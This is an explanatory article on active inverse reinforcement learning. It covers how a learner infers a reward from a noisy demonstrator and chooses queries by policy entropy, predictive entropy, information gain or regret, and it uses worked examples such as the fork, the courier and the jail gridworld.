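# Active inverse reinforcement learning: using uncertainty about the reward to choose what to ask a demonstrator

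## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and choosing the next question

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from how they behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998, though control theorists had worked on a close relative since the 1960s. He and Andrew Ng first formalised it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

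One reason to infer a reward from demonstrations is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer could give +1 to any action that brings the car's speed closer to its neighbour's, and −1 to any action that does the opposite. But this reward leaves out the gaps in front and behind, and adding them takes more tuning. Human drivers already make these trade-offs, so recordings of their merges contain information that the designer would otherwise have to guess.

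Most IRL algorithms take whatever demonstrations they get. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm ask for particular ones, and to their knowledge were the first to do so. From here on, the demonstrator is the person or simulated expert whose actions reveal the reward, the learner is the system that infers the reward and picks the questions, and a query is one request to the demonstrator.

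### States, policies and Q-values

Nearly all of this work models the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner usually knows every part of the process except the reward.

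A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards received while following the policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps adds $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ to the return. The value $V^\pi_r(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ and reward $r$. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, $V^*_r(s)$, in every state $s$.

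The quantity that does most of the work in IRL is the Q-value: the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards,

$$Q^*_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*_r(s',a').$$

An action's Q-value includes its delayed consequences, so a single observed action can provide information about rewards in places the demonstrator has not reached yet. For example, a turn into a slow side street can have the highest Q-value at a junction if it avoids a long queue later.

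### From actions to a belief about the reward

Behaviour alone never identifies a single reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. Nontrivial rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state process in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one state, which sometimes leads by chance to either of two others. The demonstrator may value that state for itself or may only want to reach one of the other two, and the actions would look the same either way. Ramachandran and Amir therefore keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing a single best one.

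For that the learner needs a model of how rewards lead to actions. The standard one is the Boltzmann demonstrator, who picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,b)\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach the optimal ones. The relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values, and an action whose Q-value is higher by $\Delta$ is $\exp(\beta\Delta)$ times as likely. With $\beta = 2$, a difference of 1 makes the better action 7.4 times as likely and a difference of 3 makes it about 400 times as likely, so large mistakes are much rarer than small ones. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ changes none of these probabilities, so a value of $\beta$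 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

Most active methods assume that the demonstrator has one stable reward and one fixed error rate, though this may not be true of real people. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of treating $\beta$ as known.

Given the model, Bayes' rule does the rest. The learner starts with a prior $p(r)$, its belief before any demonstration. After the state-action pairs $D = \{(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)\}$ its belief is the reward posterior

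$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, r).$$

Each reward gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the demonstrator's actions. Multiplying the action probabilities together assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same, so each action depends on the current state and the reward, not on earlier answers. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under every reward.

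A very small example, the fork, shows the arithmetic. There is one state, the demonstrator goes left or right, and the episode ends. The learner considers two rewards equally likely: under one of them left is better by 1, under the other right is better by 1. Let $\beta = 2$. Whichever reward is true, the demonstrator picks the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$. Suppose the answer is "left". The belief that left is better becomes

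$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.881}{0.5 \times 0.881 + 0.5 \times 0.119} = 0.881.$$

Each "left" multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, and each "right" divides them by the same number.

| Answers so far | Odds that left is better | Belief that left is better | Chance that the next answer is "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| left | 7.4 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| left, left | 54.6 | 0.982 | 0.867 |
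| left, right | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last column is lower than the belief beside it whenever that belief exceeds 0.5, because even a demonstrator who prefers left sometimes goes right. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of lefts and the number of rights. Five of each leave it at its starting value of 0.5, although such a split would happen only about three times in a thousand under either reward. A human observer would suspect that the demonstrator has no preference, but the learner cannot reach that conclusion because neither reward in its prior allows for indifference.

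The sum is easy to compute with two candidate rewards. In a gridworld (a toy map of squares) with a separate reward on each of a hundred squares, the posterior covers a hundred unknown numbers and has no closed form outside a few special cases. The learner therefore draws a list of samples $r_1,\dots,r_N$, in which probable rewards appear more often than improbable ones, and averages over the list instead of doing the exact calculation. After one "left" at the fork, a list of 1,000 samples would hold about 881 copies of the reward that favours left. Ramachandran and Amir produced such lists with a random walk through the space of rewards. This takes a lot of computation because the learner must compute Q-values for each reward the walk visits. Lopes and colleagues report around 12,000 samples for one gridworld of 100 states, with a decision process to solve for each. *Q-based Variational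 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this computation by fitting a distribution to the Q-values directly, from which the rewards follow in one step.

### The apprentice policy and its regret

In many applications the learner must eventually act. The policy it would follow given its current belief is called the apprentice policy. This is usually the policy with the highest expected return under the posterior. For any fixed policy, the value is a linear function of the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir used this to prove that the learner can find the best policy by solving only one ordinary decision process, with the posterior mean as its reward.

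Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead plan for the single most probable reward, which can give very different results from planning for the mean reward. Suppose the learner gives probability 0.6 to a reward under which a shortcut beats the main road by 1, and 0.4 to a reward under which the shortcut is worse by 10. If the learner plans for the most probable reward, it takes the shortcut. If it plans for the mean reward, it stays on the main road, because the shortcut is worse by 3.4 on average.

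An apprentice can also do better than its demonstrator. If left is better at the fork, the demonstrator still goes right 12% of the time, while an apprentice that has seen it go left twice always goes left.

Regret measures what the apprentice still loses. It is the return that the policy gives up against the optimal policy under the same reward, averaged over starting states:

$$R^{\pi}_r = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho}\big[\,V^*_r(s_0) - V^{\pi}_r(s_0)\,\big].$$

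The learner does not know the true reward, so it has only a distribution over its own regret. After one "left" at the fork, that distribution puts probability 0.881 on a regret of 0 and 0.119 on a regret of 1, so the expected regret is 0.119. A second "left" would lower the expected regret to 0.018, while a "right" would raise it back to 0.5. Researchers who simulate the demonstrator know the true reward, so they can report the learner's actual regret.

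Immediate regret is the loss from the apprentice's action in one state if all later actions are optimal: $V^*_r(s) - Q^*_r(s,\pi(s))$. If a route has two junctions and the apprentice errs only at the second, its regret from the first junction is positive, but its immediate regret at the first is zero. The total regret is the sum of the immediate regrets, each weighted by the apprentice's discounted number of visits to that state.

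The distance between the learned reward and the true one can be a misleading measure of how well the apprentice will act. Arora and Doshi point out that rescaling a reward does not change the optimal policy, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. The apprentice also does not need the exact reward. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) may never recover the expert's reward, but its policy performs close to the expert's when judged by that reward.

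### Why the learner chooses, and how

Active learning means using what a system already knows to choose the most informative data. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) surveys the idea across robotics and machine learning. In IRL, the scarce resource is the demonstrator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's position, mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

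Ordinary demonstrations can also miss the situations that matter most. A month of recordings of a careful driver will contain many hours of lane-keeping and perhaps no near-collisions, but Bajgar and colleagues note that such risky situations are exactly where people want a system to be reliable. The demonstrator can't easily fill the gap unprompted. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a person shows a robot how to put a vase in the middle of a table. The person knows whether the vase should go in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a certain cup, but may not notice that the demonstration doesn't show which.

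Some demonstrations provide no information about which candidate reward is correct. If we add a second state to the fork example where both rewards favour the same action by the same margin, each action there is equally probable under both rewards. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probabilities of both rewards by the same number, which leaves the belief unchanged after normalisation. Even a hundred demonstrations in that state would therefore be less informative than one at the fork.

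The active loop tries to avoid such questions:

1. Start with some demonstrations, or with none and only the prior.
2. Compute the reward posterior, in practice a list of samples.
3. Score every query on offer with a selection criterion, a formula for how useful the answer is likely to be.
4. Put the query with the highest score to the demonstrator.
5. Add the answer to the data and update the posterior.
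6. Stop, or go back to step 3.

Lopes and colleagues set no stopping rule, so their algorithm keeps repeating. Bajgar and colleagues stop after a fixed number of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues stop once a pessimistic estimate of the apprentice's regret falls below a threshold in every state, which gives the user a reason to believe that the apprentice has seen enough. Early scores rest on a poor estimate of the reward, so Villin and colleagues go through all the available environments in turn before using the scores to choose among them.

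A learner can ask the demonstrator for a single action in a given state, a whole trajectory from a given start, a critique of something the learner has done, or a demonstration in a given environment. Methods differ more fundamentally in how they choose the query, because the learner can be uncertain about the reward, about what the demonstrator will do, or about how much worse its own policy is than the optimal one. A query that reduces one of these uncertainties may do little to reduce another.

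Lopes and colleagues first illustrate the loop with 21 states on a line from −1 to 1 and two actions, which move one point left or right. The true reward is a parabola that peaks at 0.15. The learner is told that the reward is a parabola, but not where it peaks or which way it opens. Six demonstrations at the ends of the line, all pointing inwards, show only that the peak lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The learner then asks for the action at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The optimal actions there are right, left, right and left, so the peak must lie between 0.1 and 0.2. By the fifth iteration, the learner's policy has converged to the optimal one.

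This procedure is roughly the bisection method, as its inventors note, and it is hard to beat because the peak could have been in any of sixteen gaps between neighbouring points, and four left-or-right answers are just enough to tell them apart. The setting was easy, though. The answers were almost free of noise, and two numbers determined the whole reward, so an answer at one point narrowed down what was plausible at all the others.

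## Uncertainty about the reward, about the demonstrator's action and about the learner's loss

In the parabola example, each answer narrowed down the reward, made the demonstrator's next action easier to predict and improved the apprentice policy, because all three depended only on the position of the peak. In most tasks, a query can reduce one of these uncertainties and leave the others almost unchanged.

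Uncertainty about the reward doesn't show the learner which state to ask about. Each sample from the reward posterior is a reward function covering every state, so the posterior, as Lopes and colleagues put it, "does not differentiate between states". They give the example of a state with only one available action. The learner may not know what reward that action brings, but the demonstrator will take it under every candidate reward, so the learner gains no information about the reward from seeing it.

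The demonstrator chooses actions by their Q-values, which include later rewards, so the learner can't reliably choose which state to ask about from uncertainty about the local reward alone. To rank states, it has to work out what each sampled reward function implies for behaviour in each state. In their 2026 paper on variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues note that most selection criteria need a distribution over Q-values or policies. AVRIL, an earlier approximate method, produces a reward posterior but no such distribution.

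### Ignorance and noise

The demonstrator's next action can be hard to predict because the learner doesn't know the reward, or because the demonstrator acts partly at random. Asking questions can reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Entropy measures both kinds in the same unit, which is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one outcome is certain and $\ln n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely.

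The predictive action entropy $H(a \mid s, D)$ is the entropy of the learner's forecast of the next action in state $s$, after averaging over the reward posterior. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(a \mid s, D) = I(a; r \mid s, D) + \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\big[H(a \mid s, r)\big].$$

The last term is the noise, which is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the learner knew the reward. The other term, $I$, is the mutual information between the action and the reward, which is how much the learner can expect to learn about the reward from the action.

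At the fork with $\beta = 2$, the learner's first forecast is 50–50, with an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. If it knew the reward, its forecast would be 0.881 to 0.119, with an entropy of 0.365. The difference, 0.328 nats, is the information the answer gives about the reward. The entropy of the learner's belief about which reward is true falls by the same amount, from 0.693 to 0.365, whichever answer it gets. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out that the two calculations agree for any model because mutual information is symmetric. They describe the best query as one where the overall forecast is uncertain but each candidate explanation gives a confident forecast, so that the candidates disagree.

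| Answers so far at the fork | Predictive action entropy | Information about the reward | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.693 | 0.328 | 0.365 |
| left | 0.514 | 0.149 | 0.365 |
| left, left | 0.392 | 0.027 | 0.365 |

After the demonstrator has chosen left twice, the next action is still fairly unpredictable, but almost all of the remaining entropy comes from noise in the demonstrator's choices. The predictive entropy never falls below 0.365, however many times the learner asks.

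Suppose the demonstrator is in a locked cell with four actions, and the learner knows that all four have the same effect. The demonstrator picks each with probability 1/4, so the split is $1.386 = 0 + 1.386$. The predictive entropy is twice that of the fork, but there is nothing to learn. According to Houlsby and colleagues, choosing queries by predictive entropy alone works if the noise is the same everywhere. If the noise varies, the learner can keep returning to the noisiest places.

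In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) simulated a 7×7 gridworld with random rewards. Querying by action entropy did better than random querying at first and then levelled off. They say this may have happened because much of the entropy left by then was the demonstrator's own randomness.

The learner needs $\beta$ as well as its forecast to find the split. At the fork, the first forecast is 50–50 for any $\beta$, so the predictive entropy is always 0.693. But the information term is 0.653 if $\beta = 5$ and only 0.030 if $\beta = 0.5$. A learner that assumes too high a $\beta$ will therefore overestimate how much information each answer will give it.

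Researchers disagree about how much meaning to read into the two terms. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts that the identity is mathematically correct but argues that its terms are poor measures of how uncertain a prediction is. This objection matters less for choosing queries, where the information term is used to find data that reduce uncertainty about a parameter. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a more relevant criticism, which is that the information term only estimates how much predictive uncertainty more data will remove in the long run, and the estimate can be far off. For example, if the demonstrator has no preference at the fork, the learner again expects to gain 0.328 nats from the next answer whenever the lefts and rights are equal in number, even after hundreds of answers that have taught it nothing.

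### Ambiguity that more answers cannot remove

Lopes and colleagues separate two sources of uncertainty about the reward. First, the learner may have seen too few actions in some states to know the demonstrator's policy there. More queries can fix this. Second, several rewards can fit the same policy, so some uncertainty remains even if the learner knows the policy perfectly.

The main source of this lasting ambiguity is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and change the reward to

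$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the new reward subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the old reward and adds the discounted $\Phi(s')$. Along any route these terms cancel except for the first subtraction, so every Q-value in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. A Boltzmann demonstrator responds only to differences between Q-values, so its behaviour does not change.

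For example, suppose a courier at a junction can deliver a parcel next door for a reward of 1 or drive to a depot. At the depot, the courier can collect a parcel for a reward of 2 or leave it, and then the task ends. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi = 2$ at the depot and 0 elsewhere.

| Place and action | Original reward | Original Q-value | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
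| Junction: deliver next door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Junction: drive to the depot | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Depot: collect the parcel | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot: leave the parcel | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The courier wants the parcel under the original reward, whereas under the shaped reward the courier likes the drive and dislikes leaving a parcel behind. Under both rewards, with $\beta = 2$, the courier drives to the depot 83% of the time and collects the parcel 98% of the time. If the learner considers only these two rewards, the information term is zero for every query and the learner's belief about the reward stays at the prior. An information term of zero can therefore mean either that the learner knows the reward or that the available queries cannot reveal it.

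Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning with extra training rewards. They proved that it preserves the optimal policy. Without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what remains uncertain about the reward after infinite data from a Boltzmann demonstrator, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, the full policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. If the learner sees only trajectories, the rewards in states that the demonstrator can never reach are also undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement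 Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping has as many free dimensions as there are states. A task with 100 states, four actions and no end has 400 reward values, and 100 dimensions of that space remain undetermined however long the demonstrator acts. The prior can reduce this ambiguity. For example, if the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action, it can rule out most shaped versions.

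An optimal demonstrator would leave the learner even more uncertain about the reward. An optimal courier would always drive and always collect, so the learner could infer which actions are better but not by how much. The learner can also infer the size of the differences from the Boltzmann courier's mistakes, provided that it knows $\beta$ and the noise has this form.

Villin and colleagues measure how much each possible change to the reward would alter the demonstrator's behaviour. The larger the effect, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs to detect the change. If the effect is zero, as with potential shaping, the learner can't detect the change from any number of demonstrations. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for machine learning in general, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that requires a different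 source of data.

In IRL, the different source can be a changed environment. Suppose the road to the depot is now blocked half the time, and the task ends if the courier meets the block. Under the original reward, the drive is worth only 0.9 and the courier takes it 45% of the time. Under the shaped reward, which is given for setting out, the drive is still worth 1.8 and the courier takes it 83% of the time. A few demonstrations on the unreliable road would begin to distinguish the two rewards.

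Some ambiguity remains even after this. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider optimal demonstrators in tasks that never end. The learner cannot distinguish a reward of (1, 2, 3, 4) on four states from (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in any environment, because the two differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Amin and Singh regard both as representing the same incentives, so the learner loses nothing by failing to tell them apart.

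### Learning the reward and acting well

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish two objectives in their work on PAC apprenticeship learning. Under the reward-learning objective, the learner tries to minimize the entropy of the reward posterior. This suits a scientist who wants to know what motivates a mouse in a maze. Under the apprenticeship objective, the learner only needs a policy that performs well, which can mean a high expected return or, more strictly, a high probability that its regret is below a set limit.

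Potential shaping is harmless if the apprentice will work in the environment where it learned, since either version of the courier's reward leads it to the depot and the parcel, but it can be harmful elsewhere. An apprentice with the shaped reward would still set out on the unreliable road, even though the drive is worth 0.9 by the original reward and the parcel next door is worth 1. Amin and Singh therefore give transfer to new settings as one reason to identify the reward itself. Houlsby and colleagues argue more broadly for learning the parameters because a designer may not know in advance what the model will be used for, or may want it to do well at many tasks.

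The objectives can also diverge in a single state. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, the learner knows that one action gives a reward of either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and that the other gives 1. The apprentice should take the first action in either case, so its regret is zero, but its uncertainty about the reward is still 0.693 nats, the same as at the fork.

A demonstration would hardly reduce that uncertainty. With $\beta = 2$, the demonstrator picks the better action 99.97% of the time if it is worth 5 and 99.9994% of the time if it is worth 7. One answer provides about 0.0001 nats of information, so the learner would need thousands of answers to tell which value is correct. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer provides 0.009 nats, over eighty times as much, because the demonstrator makes mistakes more often and their frequency shows how much better the action is.

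The next table compares this state with four others. One of them, the high-stakes fork, is new. A wrong turn there gives 10 less reward than the right one, and the learner is already 90% sure which way is right. In every row, $\beta = 2$ and the task ends after one action.

| Where the learner could ask | Predictive action entropy | Information about the reward | Expected regret there |
|---|---|---|---|
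| Only one action available | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four actions known to be equal | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| One action worth 5 or 7, the other 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| The original fork | 0.693 | 0.328 | 0.5 |
| The high-stakes fork | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.0 |

A learner that asks where the demonstrator's action is least predictable picks the state with four equal actions and learns nothing about the reward. If it maximises information about the reward, it picks the original fork by a margin of 0.003 nats. If it chooses by expected loss, it picks the high-stakes fork, where one answer removes nearly all of the expected regret of 1. At the original fork, one answer lowers the expected regret only from 0.5 to 0.119.

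*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) describes a similar mismatch outside IRL. Gaining information about a model's parameters can fail to improve the predictions someone needs, because this measure of information doesn't account for which inputs the model will receive. For an apprentice, those inputs correspond to the states it will visit.

Bajgar and colleagues simulated a criterion that weighted regret by how often the apprentice would visit each state. On a 10×10 gridworld where every task began in one of two states, it reached zero regret by the fiftieth query. A criterion that targeted the reward and an unweighted regret criterion both did worse on regret. On an 8×8 gridworld where tasks could begin anywhere, the reward and regret criteria performed about equally well on both objectives. The results are averages over only 16 random instances of each gridworld, but they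 are consistent with the idea that learning the reward of almost any square helps the apprentice act when it can start anywhere.

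## Entropy criteria: asking where the demonstrator's behaviour is most uncertain

Lopes and colleagues score each state by converting every sampled reward into a policy and measuring how much the policies disagree there. If all the policies agree in a state, the learner already knows how the demonstrator tends to act there. The learner asks about the state where they disagree most, because the demonstrator's answer will fit some sampled rewards better than others.

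### Policy entropy

One round of the 2009 algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ from the reward posterior.
2. Solve the decision process for each $r_i$, which gives the probability $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ of every action in every state.
3. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bins. For each state and action, find the share $\mu_{sa}(k)$ of the $N$ probabilities that falls in bin $k$.
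4. Compute the entropy of these shares for each action and average over the actions:

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_{sa}(k)\,\ln \mu_{sa}(k).$$

5. Ask for the demonstrator's action in the state with the highest $\bar H(s)$, breaking ties arbitrarily, and add the answer to the data.

This score is the policy entropy. It measures the spread of the learner's belief about the demonstrator's action probabilities, whereas the predictive action entropy measures how hard the next action is to predict. At the fork with $\beta = 2$ and ten bins, one candidate reward gives "left" a probability of 0.881 and the other gives it 0.119, so the two fall in different bins. Before any answer, each of these two bins holds half the samples and the policy entropy is 0.693 nats. It falls to 0.365 after one "left" and to 0.090 after two. The predictive action entropy is still 0.392 at that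 point because the demonstrator's choices are noisy.

The learner bins the probabilities because they are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity has no lower bound. For a belief spread evenly over an interval of width $w$, the entropy is $\ln w$, which is negative when $w < 1$ and falls without limit as the learner becomes certain. The entropy computed from bin counts can't fall below zero. But it doesn't reflect differences between probabilities in the same bin, so the choice of $K$ affects which questions the learner asks.

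Averaging over actions also lowers a state's score when some of its actions are known to be bad. Suppose a state has four actions, and the learner is certain that two are bad but as uncertain about the other two as it was at the fork. The entropies are 0.693, 0.693, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.347, half the fork's score, although the learner faces the same choice in both places. In a gridworld where every state has the same number of actions, averaging favours states where more of the actions are in doubt.

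### Why the parabola example resembles bisection

Policy entropy explains why the learner in the example with 21 states on a line asked at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order. Lopes and colleagues set $\beta$ to 500, so nearly every sampled policy goes right with a probability close to 0 or 1, depending on which side of the state its peak lies. Nearly all samples therefore fall into the two outer bins, and the score in a state is the entropy of the split between samples with a peak to the left and samples with a peak to the right. The score is highest where the split is even, so the learner asks near the median of its belief about the peak.

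The next table gives the scores on the assumption that every gap between neighbouring points is an equally likely place for the peak.

| Query | Gaps still possible | Gaps to the left and right | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8 and 8 | 0.693 | right |
| 0.3 | 8 | 3 and 5 | 0.662 | left |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.637 | right |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.693 | left |

A question at 0.7 in the first round would have scored only 0.234, because fifteen of the sixteen gaps predict the same answer.

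With exact bisection, the learner would have asked at 0.4 in the second round, where the score is 0.693. The learner estimated its scores from 400 samples, and either sampling error or an uneven belief about the peak could have moved the maximum to 0.3. Asking at 0.3 did no harm here, but if the answer had been "right", five gaps would have remained, and the learner might have needed five questions in all instead of four.

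Lopes and colleagues also tried the algorithm on the puddle world, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal while avoiding a puddle. The learner had to infer the locations of the goal and the puddle, how good the goal was and how bad the puddle was. It could ask about ten states per round, and it chose states around the goal and the puddle. This makes sense because samples that put the goal in slightly different places recommend different moves near it but similar directions from far away. The paper shows a single run with no comparison to random querying, so the example illustrates which states the algorithm asks about but doesn't measure how many questions this saves.

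### Sampling only near the most likely reward

Most of the computation goes into drawing the samples. Lopes and colleagues cite a bound from Ramachandran and Amir under which the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of reward parameters, if every reward is small enough. Rescaling the rewards to meet this condition would not change the optimal policy, but it would change the Boltzmann probabilities and therefore the posterior. If the learner cannot rescale, the bound grows exponentially.

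Their variant that needs less computation replaces the first step of the algorithm. The learner starts from a guess at the reward and repeatedly adjusts it to make the observed actions more probable. With a uniform prior, these adjustments lead towards the most probable reward, $r^*$. For simplicity, the learner treats the optimal policy as fixed when calculating each adjustment, which is accurate except at rewards where a tiny change would alter the best action. It then samples only near $r^*$ and computes policy entropy as before. In a gridworld with 100 states, this took about 50 adjustments and 20 samples, so the learner solved 70 decision processes instead of around 12,000.

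The saving depends on the posterior having one peak. If it has several, the climb may stop at a minor one, and the samples will leave out the others. In the fork example, the most probable reward after one "left" favours left. Samples taken close to that reward all recommend left, so the policy entropy is zero and the learner would not ask again, although it still has a 12% chance of being wrong. The full algorithm would score the same state 0.365.

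### Entropy along a trajectory

These methods ask for one action at a time. Bajgar and colleagues point out that, for a task such as driving, a person would find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated snapshots. With a longer demonstration like this, the learner chooses where it starts and has to score everything that might follow.

In an early proposal, from Lopes's slides *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner computes the policy entropy of every state, treats these scores as rewards, plans the route with the highest total, and queries that trajectory. As sketched in the slides, the scores stay fixed during planning, so a second visit to an uncertain state adds as much to the total as the first. The best route could therefore keep returning to one uncertain state, even if a single visit would have resolved most of the uncertainty there.

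In 2023 Kweon, Hwang and Park used predictive action entropy instead. As Bajgar and colleagues describe the method, the learner picks the starting state $s_0$ that maximises

$$\alpha(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H(a \mid s_t, D)\;\Big|\; s_0\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the learner simulates from $s_0$ by drawing each action from its current forecast. The score is the total unpredictability that the learner expects to meet on the way.

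This sum counts some uncertainty more than once. Suppose a route has two junctions in a row, each with the same choice and stakes as the fork, and one preference decides both. The sum is $2 \times 0.693 = 1.386$ nats. But knowing the answer at the first junction lowers the entropy of the second answer to 0.514 nats, so their joint entropy is only 1.207 nats. Of that, 0.477 nats is information about the reward, and the rest is noise. The sum also grows with the length of the trajectory, whether or not the later steps reveal anything new.

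### The jail

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld that exposes a more serious problem with the method. It is a 6×6 map on which an agent can stay put or move in one of four directions. Ordinary squares have a reward of −1, the goal has a reward of 100, and the remaining terrain is mud, water and lava. The learner knows the type of every square and has to infer only the rewards of mud, water and lava, which it knows lie between −100 and 0. In the map in their 2025 paper, these three rewards are −20, −30 and −50. The bottom-left square is a jail, which an agent can enter but never leave.

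The jail is a version of the locked cell with five actions instead of four. Its predictive action entropy is therefore $\ln 5 = 1.609$ nats, the maximum for five actions, and all of it is noise. A demonstration that starts there never ends, so Bajgar and colleagues had to cut trajectories off at 15 steps in their 2024 experiments. This gives the jail a score of $15 \times 1.609 = 24.1$. No other start can score higher, and another start can match the jail only if every action along the way is completely unpredictable.

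The demonstrator's answer doesn't change the learner's forecast, so the jail has the same score in the next round and the learner asks there again. In the experiments, it never asked anywhere else. In the 2025 version, Bajgar and colleagues compared action entropy with two information-based criteria, one about the reward and one about the apprentice's regret. Both led to an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs, while the learner using action entropy learned nothing useful.

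A designer who noticed the jail could forbid questions there and in states where the task has already ended. The single-action version of the method would always choose those end states if it could, because actions have no effect in them. But the problem can appear without an exact tie among all actions. If three actions are tied for best and the others are much worse, the entropy is about $\ln 3 = 1.099$, however well the learner knows the reward. In a state where the learner can't tell which of two actions is better but knows that the rest are bad, the entropy is at most about $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The learner would ask about the three-way tie first and would keep returning to it.

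Bajgar and colleagues report a similar failure in an 8×8 gridworld with random rewards and no jail, where querying by action entropy stopped producing much improvement after about 50 of the 150 queries. They attribute this to states where several actions were similarly good. The failure is total and immediate with the jail, but the random gridworld is better evidence that the criterion is unreliable, because nobody designed it to defeat the method.

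Bajgar and colleagues also tested the entropy of the Q-values in 2024. Q-values include later rewards, so uncertainty about them was expected to indicate where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain. On the map with the jail, this did better than random querying at first but then worse, because the learner kept sampling states whose uncertainty it couldn't reduce. On a random map it had no advantage even at the start. One likely reason is that when a square's reward is the same whatever the demonstrator does there, uncertainty about it affects all five Q-values equally and so doesn't affect the choice of action.

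### Does policy entropy have the same fault?

The 2009 rule, as Lopes and colleagues defined it, doesn't have the jail problem, although Bajgar and colleagues attribute the problem to that rule too in an appendix to the 2024 paper. In the jail, every sampled reward gives each action a probability of exactly 1/5, so all the samples fall in one bin, the policy entropy is zero, and the learner asks about another state.

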